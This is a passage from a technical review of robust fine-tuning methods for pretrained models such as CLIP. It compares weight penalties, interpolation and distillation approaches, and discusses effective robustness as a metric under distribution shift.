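A layer can move outwards while its gradient points inwards because Adam has momentum, which keeps the layer moving in the direction of its earlier steps, and because Adam rescales each parameter's step. With plain gradient descent and small steps, this could not happen, and r would be zero. SPD therefore works largely by correcting the optimizer's overshoot.

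Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B on each of DomainNet's six domains and tested it on the other five. SPD was 4 to 12 points more accurate than AdamW under shift for every training domain, and more accurate in-distribution for all but one. L2-SP brought no gain on average.

On a segmentation task, where the model labels every pixel, SPD scored 60.1 on images with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness, compared with 56.7 for L2-SP and 44.0 for unpenalised fine-tuning. The pretrained network in that task feeds a large, randomly initialised decoder, so a penalty should help if the distortion theory is right. But unpenalised fine-tuning also trailed L2-SP by 7.4 points on clean images, which suggests that the baseline recipe was simply poor.

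For language models, they combined SPD with LoRA, whose correction to the pretrained weights starts at zero. Staying close to the pretrained model then means keeping the correction small, so L2-SP becomes ordinary weight decay. On eight common-sense reasoning benchmarks, SPD raised LLaMA-7B's average from 74.7 to 77.8 percent. The gain is weak evidence about robustness because the training data came from the same benchmarks and the baseline scores came from an earlier paper rather than matched runs.

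A better test used PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning on one question set, it averaged 62.6 percent on nine others with ordinary LoRA and 63.6 percent with SPD. The gain is small, but it appeared on eight of the nine sets.

### Penalties compared with interpolation

Wortsman and colleagues compared WiSE-FT with several alternatives, including L2-SP. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 with penalties of different strengths on distance from the zero-shot weights. No strength matched the combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data that WiSE-FT's interpolation gave.

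Later comparisons gave consistent results. The table combines results from the FTP and SPD studies for CLIP's ViT-B after training on ImageNet. The last column averages ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and -Sketch. Scores on -A and -R are lower than in earlier tables because the models had to choose among all 1,000 classes.

| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 67.7 | 48.6 |
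| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| LP-FT | 83.0 | 46.6 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| Full fine-tuning, then WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| FTP, then WiSE-FT | 82.6 | 56.2 |
| SPD, then WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 56.5 |

(The published averages for full fine-tuning and WiSE-FT are 47.0 and 55.6, which do not match the four separate accuracies behind them.)

L2-SP makes no real difference here. It also had no effect in the TPGM study, where every model started from the class-name head. Tian and colleagues suspect that L2-SP combines badly with the elaborate training recipes for transformers, but it worked well on the segmentation task, which also used a transformer. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty mainly repairs damage from a randomly initialised part, and a class-name head causes less of that damage.

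SPD and FTP improve accuracy under distribution shift and, unlike WiSE-FT, don't reduce ImageNet accuracy. WiSE-FT's interpolation gains more than twice as much under shift, but the comparison favours it because Tian and colleagues chose its α using average accuracy over ImageNet and the shifted test sets. When both models are interpolated, SPD's lead over full fine-tuning under shift shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7, so interpolation recovers most of what the selective penalty protects.

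TPGM shares features with both approaches. For CLIP's ViT-B, Tian and colleagues applied it only once, after fine-tuning. Projection multiplies the change in a layer's weights by a number between 0 and 1, so this amounts to WiSE-FT with a separate α for each group of weights, chosen on in-distribution data. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.2 percent, while the average on ImageNet-A, -R and -Sketch rose from 40.6 to 48.6 percent. WiSE-FT raised that average to 50.7 percent, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 82.1 percent.

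Penalties remain useful where interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fails. For CLIP's ResNet-50, accuracy collapses between the two. PaliGemma's zero-shot answers were poor, and interpolating towards its pretrained weights cut the average over the nine shifted question sets to 53.5 percent, nine points below ordinary LoRA.

### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

All these methods assume that models with nearby weights behave similarly. In the linear model, when a weight moves by δ, the squared changes in the outputs on the training data sum to sδ². The same movement therefore has ninety times the effect in a direction with s = 9 as in one with s = 0.1. The weights can also move far without changing the model's behaviour, for example when two hidden units swap places.

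Tian and colleagues give a partial guarantee for the MARS distance. If the absolute changes to the weights in each row of a linear layer sum to at most γ, and no input exceeds c in absolute value, then no output of that layer changes by more than γc. Over many layers, these bounds compound and become very loose. They also limit only the size of the change, and don't establish whether it makes the answer wrong.

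The most direct evidence comes from the SPD study, where Tian and colleagues varied the strength of both penalties while fine-tuning CLIP on clip art.

| Method and strength | Distance from pretrained weights | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| SPD, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |

At the same distance from the pretrained weights, 0.34, SPD is 4.2 points more accurate under distribution shift than L2-SP. Within the SPD runs, distance and OOD accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, which Tian and colleagues take as support for staying close to the pretrained weights. But in the L2-SP runs, reducing the distance by over 40 percent did not improve OOD accuracy, which is evidence against a causal link. Which weights move evidently matters more than the total distance.

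One response is to penalise changes to important weights more heavily. Li and colleagues tried this using Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the pretrained model's outputs are to each weight. This reduced forgetting of the old task by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points but did not improve accuracy on the new tasks.

Another response is to penalise changes in the outputs themselves. Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, compare the two kinds of penalty in a linear model of CLIP fine-tuning. They describe L2-SP as blending all directions, including those outside the training data. Their own formula contradicts this:

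W = (YXᵀ + λW₀)(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The columns of X are the training inputs, and Y contains the targets. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, Xᵀu is zero, so Wu equals its pretrained value, W₀u. L2-SP therefore does not change W along unseen directions, as with unpenalised fine-tuning.

L2-SP and a penalty on output changes differ inside the training span. By their formulas, the output penalty moves the model the same fraction of the way to the task optimum in every direction, 1/(1 + λ). WiSE-FT does the same in this model with α = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, both go halfway in every direction, while L2-SP goes 90 percent of the way in the strong direction and 9 percent in the weak one.

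This suggests a reason why L2-SP did worse than interpolation on CLIP. Keeping half of the pretrained behaviour in the strong direction requires λ = 9, and the weak direction then moves only 1 percent of the way. If recognising a painted dog depends on the same strong directions as recognising a photographed one, L2-SP loses pretrained behaviour needed to recognise the painted dog, unless the penalty is strong enough to prevent most other learning. This is a conjecture from a linear model, but it is consistent with the failure of every penalty strength in the sweep by Wortsman and colleagues.

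## Preserving the pretrained model's training objective and outputs

The distance between two models' weights poorly predicts how differently they behave, so some methods preserve the pretrained model's behaviour directly. They keep training the model with its pretraining loss, or penalise changes in its outputs or features while it learns the new task.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with its original loss

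Ordinary fine-tuning changes CLIP's objective from matching images with captions to picking one class from a fixed list, with cross-entropy as the loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, kept the original objective instead. Their method, FLYP, turns every label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", and trains both encoders on the resulting pairs. For a batch of B pairs, the loss is

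−Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) − Σᵢ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to caption j. The first sum rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The fine-tuned model classifies images in the same way as the zero-shot model.

When applied to labelled data, this loss treats some correct captions as wrong. If a batch contains two images of lemons, the loss pushes each image away from the other's caption, although that caption is also correct. With 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40 percent of images share a class with another image in the batch. With only two equally common classes, about half of the captions treated as wrong are correct.

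The table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Full fine-tuning starts from the class-name head. For the last two columns, Goyal and colleagues averaged each model's weights with the zero-shot weights and chose α by in-distribution validation accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | ImageNet, interpolated | Five shifted sets, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | | |
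| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| L2-SP | 81.7 | 57.8 | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.3 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.1 |

Without interpolation, FLYP was 5.3 points more accurate than full fine-tuning on the shifted sets, while LP-FT, which uses cross-entropy, was 5.4 points more accurate. Keeping the pretraining loss therefore protected robustness no better than training the head first. On ImageNet-R, FLYP's accuracy was 71.4 percent, down from 77.7 percent for the zero-shot model. FLYP has a clear lead under shift once its weights are interpolated.

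Results on two other shifts are less decisive. On wildlife camera photographs, FLYP scored 52.2 in-distribution, compared with 49.7 for LP-FT, but its OOD score of 35.6 (±1.2) was close to full fine-tuning's 35.0. These are F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications, averaged over the classes. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 41.3 percent with FLYP, 40.4 with LP-FT and 39.2 with full fine-tuning, with uncertainties of 0.7 to 1.0 points.

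### Is the change of objective to blame?

FLYP differs from ordinary fine-tuning in several ways, so Goyal and colleagues changed its components separately. The table shows how each change affected the wildlife scores.

| Change to FLYP | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the contrastive loss with cross-entropy, still training both encoders | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Freeze the text encoder | −2.5 | −1.3 |
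| Add cross-entropy with equal weight | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Add cross-entropy with ten times the weight | −5.0 | −2.7 |

Every change lowered both scores, although the smaller OOD differences are within measurement uncertainty. On ImageNet, a single caption template worked as well as 80. Surprisingly, removing the false penalties for images of the same class lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class medical dataset. Goyal and colleagues conclude that FLYP works because its loss exactly matches the pretraining loss, including its flaws.

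FLYP only approximately matches CLIP's pretraining, which used batches of 32,768 varied captions from the web, whereas FLYP used batches of 256 or 512 captions built from templates. All the models in these experiments also had contrastive pretraining, so the contrastive loss may be better for fine-tuning regardless of how the model was pretrained. To separate the two explanations, one could take a network pretrained with cross-entropy and fine-tune it with each loss. If matching the pretraining loss matters, cross-entropy should do better.

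Later results show that a model can keep its robustness under a new objective. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained only the image encoder and head, with cross-entropy, and penalised the squared change in each image's features:

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖r − r₀‖²

Here r is the image's current feature vector and r₀ is its pretrained one. Average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch was 64.5 percent, compared with 60.6 for FLYP and 59.1 for plain fine-tuning, and ImageNet accuracy was 82.8. The FLYP and plain fine-tuning figures come from an earlier study, but the gap of about four points over FLYP is large for this benchmark. Changing the objective may do some harm, but holding the features in place prevents more of the loss of robustness than keeping the pretraining objective does.

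### Self-distillation and its link to interpolation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or features of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or averaged copy of the student. The simplest version uses the pretrained model as a fixed teacher, and the feature penalty above is an example.

The linear analysis by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues shows what static distillation does. Their image encoder is a matrix W with pretrained value W₀, and the text encoder stays frozen. If the columns of X are the training images and Y contains the targets derived from their captions, the loss is

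½‖WX − Y‖² + (λ/2)‖WX − W₀X‖²

(The squared error stands in for the contrastive loss, whose linear version has no minimum by itself.) Let P be the matrix that projects any input onto the training span, and let W* be the smallest matrix that best fits the targets. Gradient descent from W₀ then converges to the following solutions:

plain fine-tuning: W₁ = W₀(I − P) + W*

static distillation: W(λ) = W₀(I − P/(1 + λ)) + W*/(1 + λ)

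Both leave the encoder unchanged outside the training span. Inside it, plain fine-tuning replaces the pretrained solution completely, and distillation moves 1/(1 + λ) of the way. Interpolating the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models gives

(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁ = W₀ − αW₀P + αW* = W₀(I − αP) + αW*

which is the distillation solution when α = 1/(1 + λ). Distillation with λ = 1 therefore gives the same model as WiSE-FT with α = 0.5, and λ = 3 corresponds to α = 0.25. In this linear setting distillation only costs more, because each λ needs its own training run, while one fine-tuned model is enough to try every α.

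The equality depends on outputs being linear in the weights, so it fails once two layers change together, as does the match between averaged weights and averaged outputs. In the earlier two-input example, with feature weights (1, 1) and a pretrained head of 0.5, the pretrained output on the training input is 0.5 and the correct output is 1. Distillation with λ = 1 trains that output to 0.75, while plain fine-tuning followed by interpolation with α = 0.5 gives 0.733. At the unfamiliar input, distillation gives 0.681 and interpolation gives 0.666.

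Another reason distillation and interpolation can differ in a deep network is that distillation constrains the outputs only on the training images. Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same outputs on those images, and training with the distillation penalty can reach a different setting than interpolation does.

With a linear encoder, averaging two models' weights would give the same features as averaging their features. Morelli and colleagues found that in CLIP, the interpolated model's features had a CKA similarity of 0.83 to the zero-shot features, whereas the average of the two models' features had only 0.67. With the penalty on feature change, the similarity rounded to 1.00.

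In Wortsman and colleagues' results, accuracy under distribution shift was almost the same with the feature penalty (64.5 percent) as with WiSE-FT (64.4 percent). The penalised model was 1.1 points better on ImageNet. The linear analysis therefore gives a fair idea of how much robustness each method recovers, even though the resulting networks differ internally.

The penalty in *Lipsum-FT* on changes in the products of image and text features is also a form of static distillation. The text features come from random sequences of tokens, drawn from CLIP's vocabulary at each training step. The texts are meaningless, but their vectors lie in directions that the text encoder uses. If a feature vector changes by Δ and h is a text vector, the average squared change in similarity is

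average of (h·Δ)² = Δᵀ C Δ

where C is the average of hhᵀ over the random texts. This is the feature penalty again, but with more weight on directions in which text vectors are long and none on directions they never use.

### Teachers that follow the student

Static distillation has a built-in cost. In the linear model, the student always stops short of the task solution, by a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the original distance. A teacher that gradually learns the task would reduce this cost. The usual choice is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights:

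teacherₜ = ρ · teacherₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · studentₜ

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) uses such a teacher in CaRot, which adds two terms to FLYP's loss. One trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for which caption goes with which image in the batch. These soft targets are meant to improve calibration by keeping the student from becoming more confident than the teacher. The other term, ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is the last matrix of the image encoder, keeps that matrix close to orthogonal so that the features vary in many directions instead of collapsing onto a few.

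The two additions follow from an error bound that Oh and colleagues prove for two-class problems:

OOD error ≤ ID calibration error + d/σ + Δ + sampling error

Here d is the number of features, σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after scaling each feature to variance 1, and Δ is the lowest combined error that any single model could have on both kinds of data. The bound applies to calibration error, and a similar one applies to classification error. But the eigenvalues of such a covariance matrix average 1, so σ is at most 1 and d/σ is at least d. Since the error on the left can never exceed 1, the bound holds for any model and gives no information about its error. The evidence for CaRot therefore has to come from experiments.

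Asadollahzadeh and colleagues object to EMA teachers for a different reason. As the student converges, the teacher becomes more like it, and the penalty for disagreeing with the teacher shrinks toward zero. With ρ = 0.999 and an update at every step, the pretrained weights make up less than 0.01 percent of the teacher after 10,000 steps. Ten epochs on ImageNet take about 25,000 steps. When they updated CaRot's teacher at every step, it converged to the student almost immediately. Less frequent updates, such as one every 500 steps, slow this convergence but need careful tuning.

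Their own method, TRACER, replaces the EMA with a weighted average over the whole training run. The weight of each past student depends on the fraction τ of training completed at that point, in proportion to

1/√(τ(1 − τ))

The averaging weight is largest at the beginning and end of training, so the first and last tenths each contribute about 20 percent of the final teacher. If the student moved in a straight line at constant speed, this teacher would end up halfway between the pretrained and final weights, while the EMA teacher above would trail the student by only 4 percent of the distance. TRACER trains the student with the contrastive loss and four distillation terms, which match the teacher's features and image-caption similarities in different ways.

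The linear theory supports this design less than it may seem to. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the student reaches the task solution W* inside the training span and keeps W₀ outside it. This is exactly the plain fine-tuning solution W₁, though they count reaching it as an advantage over static distillation. An EMA teacher leads to the same solution sooner. TRACER's protection is therefore temporary in the linear model. They acknowledge that its pull, too, can vanish in an infinitely long run, and claim only that it persists over a finite one.

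A small experiment by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues is consistent with the broader case for distillation. They pretrained a small transformer on grey handwritten digits with captions, then fine-tuned it on digits whose colour nearly always revealed the new label. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original task by 37.9 points, and L2-SP lowered it by 13.6. Distillation from a static teacher lowered it by 1.8 points and distillation from a moving teacher by 0.1, so the static teacher provided nearly all of the benefit.

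### Comparing the methods on CLIP

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues ran the baselines themselves. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet for ten epochs with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, and averaged the results of three runs per method. Accuracies are in percent, and average calibration errors are in points.

| Method | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Calibration error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
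| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 59.5 | 18.4 |
| LP-FT | 82.4 | 59.9 | 14.7 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 61.0 | 9.1 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 64.1 | 7.3 |

The three methods that penalize changes to the model's outputs beat the two that do not, in accuracy under shift and in calibration. CaRot is the most useful comparison with FLYP because it keeps FLYP's loss and adds to it. Its 3-point gain and much lower calibration error suggest that the original objective alone leaves much of the pretrained behaviour unprotected.

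Differences of a point or two are less reliable. Using one learning rate for all methods treats them equally but may suit some better than others. Elsewhere, the same paper reports an LP-FT average over the four shifts other than ObjectNet that is 1.9 points lower than the scores behind this table imply, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

The table also omits interpolation. On those four shifts, TRACER averaged 65.5 percent, 4.9 points above FLYP. Goyal and colleagues' interpolated FLYP model scored 63.7 percent with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so averaging weights closes more than half of the gap between FLYP and TRACER. Nobody has reported how much TRACER would gain from interpolation.

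Varying TRACER's teacher tests its main idea more cleanly than comparing TRACER with other methods. Averaging all past students equally gave 63.2 percent on the five shifted sets, and giving more weight to the earliest and latest students raised this to 64.1. Favouring them even more strongly added only 0.1 points and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.9.

The results also depend on the network. With the larger ViT-L/14, TRACER scored 75.3 percent under shift, compared with 74.1 for CaRot, 70.9 for the zero-shot model and 64.1 for full fine-tuning. But with CLIP's ResNet-50, TRACER, CaRot and FLYP all scored 42.7, almost the same as the zero-shot model's 42.5. TRACER with ResNet-50 also scored 9 points below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R, so the persistent pull did not preserve that network's ability to recognise renditions.

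CaRot can also do much worse than plain fine-tuning when the pretrained model is weak at the task. In results that Morelli and colleagues compiled from an earlier study, CaRot scored 51.9 percent on in-distribution satellite images and 26.8 percent in the worst OOD region, while plain fine-tuning scored 68.6 and 40.2. The pretrained model scored only 20.4 and 18.7 zero-shot.

### Other quantities to hold fixed

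Static distillation on the training images doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on other inputs. Function-space regularisation, a method from 2025, therefore simulates OOD samples and keeps the model's predictions on them close to the pretrained model's. In the two-input example, this means penalising changes in the output at the unfamiliar input. The method can protect against distortion in directions the training data don't cover, provided the simulated samples resemble the real shift and the pretrained model's predictions on them are good.

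Difference-vector equalisation, also from 2025, holds the arrangement of the features fixed and lets their position change. For each example, it subtracts the pretrained feature vector from the current one, and trains these difference vectors to be equal across examples. If every image's features move by the same vector d, the distances between them stay the same. But if the caption vectors also stayed fixed, the score of class c would change by h(caption for c)·d for every image, which would raise or lower whole classes without helping to tell similar images apart. To learn finer distinctions, the caption vectors must change or the image features must move somewhat unequally.

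Morelli and colleagues' main method, SAE-FT, holds fixed *which* concepts the model detects in an image and lets their strengths vary. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

s = TopK(Er), r ≈ Ds

E and D are matrices, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Many of the directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features and then freeze it. During fine-tuning, one penalty discourages feature changes that the dictionary cannot express. A second penalises active directions that were inactive for the same image in the zero-shot model. Because exactly k directions are active at a time, a model that adds no new ones must also keep all the old ones. In one example,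 the zero-shot model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and fine-tuning corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" direction and weakening "schooner" without removing it.

SAE-FT scored 82.9 percent on ImageNet and 64.6 percent on the four shifted sets, 0.1 points above the plain feature penalty on each. Restricting changes to a few directions found by principal component analysis, which have no particular meaning, scored 64.5 percent on the shifted sets, the same as the plain penalty. On the satellite images, SAE-FT and the plain penalty tied at 42.8 percent in the worst region. SAE-FT led by 3.4 points on out-of-distribution wildlife photographs, though its score there varied by 1.6 points between runs.

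Morelli and colleagues also measured what share of the zero-shot model's active directions remained after fine-tuning. It was 19 percent with plain fine-tuning, 43 percent with WiSE-FT, 67 percent with the plain penalty and 78 percent with SAE-FT. The last three methods differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy under shift, so a model can lose more than half of these directions and still be about as robust as one that keeps most of them.

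## Effective robustness as a measure of fine-tuning methods

Studies of fine-tuning usually report each model's accuracy both in-distribution and under distribution shift. A model that is better at classifying ordinary photographs is usually better at classifying unusual ones too. Effective robustness is meant to separate robustness from this general improvement. It is the amount by which a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

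### The baseline and how to fit it

Taori and colleagues introduced the measure with an example of two models. One scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 percent on a shifted one, and the other scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model is slightly more accurate under shift but loses 14 points, while the first loses only 5. To judge which is more robust, one needs to know how much models of each accuracy normally lose. Taori and colleagues therefore plotted the two accuracies of 78 ImageNet models trained without any special measures for robustness, and fitted a line through them. The measure is a model's height above this line:

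effective robustness = Acc_shift − β(Acc_ref)

Acc_ref is accuracy on the in-distribution or reference test set, and Acc_shift is accuracy on the shifted set. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with reference accuracy x.

A straight line fits poorly on ordinary percentages, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. The fit therefore uses the logit, which stretches both ends of the scale:

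logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Some studies instead use the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which has a similar shape. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) used the logit and obtained a = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. A model with 80 percent on ImageNet should score 68.8 percent on ImageNet-V2, and one with 90 percent should score 82.3. The expected loss shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.7, so comparing raw losses would favour the more accurate model.

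The line holds for a wide range of models and several distribution shifts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. On the probit scale, in-distribution accuracy explained over 99 percent of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2, STL-10 and two near-replicas of CIFAR-10, and 98 percent on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, regularisation or training time, or training it on as little as 1 percent of the data, moved it along the line but not off it.

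Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Suppose there are two classes, with inputs scattered around the points μ and −μ with spread σ. The shift changes μ to pμ + qΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the spread to rσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the accuracies satisfy

probit(Acc_shift) = (p/r) · probit(Acc_ref) + (q/rσ) · cos(θ, Δ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. The cosine is then close to zero, and all classifiers fall near a line of slope p/r. But pretraining data can contain information about Δ, and a classifier that uses that information can have a sizeable positive cosine and lie above the line. In this model, effective robustness comes from information about the shift that the task's training data don't contain.

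### An example with CLIP

The table applies an invented baseline, logit(shift) = 0.9 · logit(ref) − 1, to the accuracies of the interpolated CLIP models described earlier. (In practice, each shifted test set has its own baseline.)

| α | ImageNet | Five shifted sets | Expected under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 21.7 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 60.8 | 15.9 |
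| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 66.7 | 10.2 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.7 | 2.9 |

The model at α = 0.5 beats the zero-shot model by 10.2 points on ImageNet and by 3.5 points under shift, but has less than half as much effective robustness. Choosing α to maximise effective robustness here would give α = 0, which means no fine-tuning, so the measure cannot rank methods by itself.

Part of the decline occurs because the baseline approaches 100 percent as reference accuracy does, which leaves less room above it. Measuring the height above the baseline in logits removes this effect, but the order stays the same, with 0.95 for the zero-shot model, 0.51 for α = 0.5 and 0.13 for the fine-tuned model.

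An intervention can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also define *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy with the intervention minus the shifted accuracy without it. They say a useful intervention should have positive effective and relative robustness. Interpolating with α = 0.5 meets this requirement, with a relative robustness of 8.3 points over plain fine-tuning. Adversarial training did not meet it on one of their tests, which measures how consistently a model classifies neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50s.

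### The rise and fall during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. They took six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to a wide ResNet-50, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1. They also took Big Transfer (BiT) models, large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT, and trained them on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The shifted test sets for ImageNet were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Most results are averages of five runs.

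Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked and then declined, although in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy both kept improving. By the end, it had largely disappeared on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point. The peak was generally higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining sets. Training on ImageNet between pretraining on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about 1 point.

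The models near their peak also made unusual predictions. A BiT model at its peak correctly classified 237 of the ImageNet test images that every standard ImageNet model got wrong. That is about a tenth of such images, which make up 4.8 percent of the test set. Standard models mostly misclassify the same images, which is one explanation for why they fall on a line. The pretrained model seems to misclassify different images until fine-tuning makes it more like the others.

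Effective robustness can fall without any loss of accuracy under shift. In the CLIP comparison given at the start, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 fell from 6.4 points to 0.2, measured against the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted. On ImageNet-R, the same fine-tuning lowered accuracy. Papers describe both outcomes as fine-tuning reducing robustness, even though a user would welcome the higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

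Feature distortion cannot be the general cause of the decline that Andreassen and colleagues observed, because the decline also occurred in the pretrained BiT models, where they trained only the head. In the six smaller networks, effective robustness was similar throughout training whether they trained all layers or only the last. Random initialization of the head doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the final effective robustness hardly changed when they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with the pretrained ImageNet head, mapping each CIFAR-10 class to ImageNet classes.

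A ResNet-18 fine-tuned to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69 to 39 percent on ImageNet. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data prevented most of this forgetting, keeping ImageNet accuracy at 63 percent, but did not help the network retain any more of its effective robustness.

These results count against using the decline as evidence for distortion, but they don't refute the distortion theory. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are near-replicas of the original test sets, and the theory predicts harm only under larger shifts. The theory also compares full fine-tuning with a linear probe, which can itself lose effective robustness.

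### Which models set the baseline

Changing the constant in the invented baseline from −1 to −0.8 lowers the fine-tuned CLIP model's score from 2.9 to −1.4 and the score at α = 0.5 from 10.2 to 5.9. Whether a method appears to have effective robustness can therefore depend on the models used to fit the baseline.

Real baselines vary in this way. On CIFAR-10.2 and satellite images, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife camera photographs, the fine-tuned networks fell on a different line, and changing the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning shifted it further. For ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines for models less accurate and more accurate than ResNet-50, the network used to select the dataset's images.

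When two models have the same reference accuracy, the choice of baseline doesn't change the gap in their effective robustness, because both have the same expected accuracy. The fine-tuned and α = 0.5 models have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, at 86.2 and 86.8 percent, and their effective robustness differs by 7.3 points under both baselines.

The choice of reference test is a deeper problem when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of 15 million captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference test and ImageNet-V2 was the shifted one, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference test was built from YFCC images. In each case,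 the models not trained on the reference data scored lower on it, which lowered their expected accuracy under shift and made them look more robust.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests together:

logit(β(x, y)) = a₁ · logit(x) + a₂ · logit(y) + b

Among models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on both, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22 percent of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy. Adding accuracy on LAION images raised this to 98 percent. The table gives average effective robustness, in points, on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

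| Models pretrained on LAION | ImageNet as the only reference | ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 8.3 | 4.7 |

With two references, the zero-shot models have no advantage in effective robustness, and fine-tuning no longer appears to reduce it. The result for fine-tuning is uncertain because the fine-tuned models scored 7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch but −2.3 on ObjectNet. The zero-shot average also includes models trained on only part of the LAION images. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

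Using both references helps explain why zero-shot CLIP does well on sketches and renditions, and suggests that it does about as well as its accuracy on web images predicts. But someone deciding whether to fine-tune needs to know how many shifted images each model will classify correctly, and the choice of reference doesn't change that number.

### When the line breaks or reverses

Effective robustness cannot be measured on some shifts because there is no linear trend between in-distribution and shifted accuracy to measure from. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, the shifted test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance level, to 95 percent at the new hospital.

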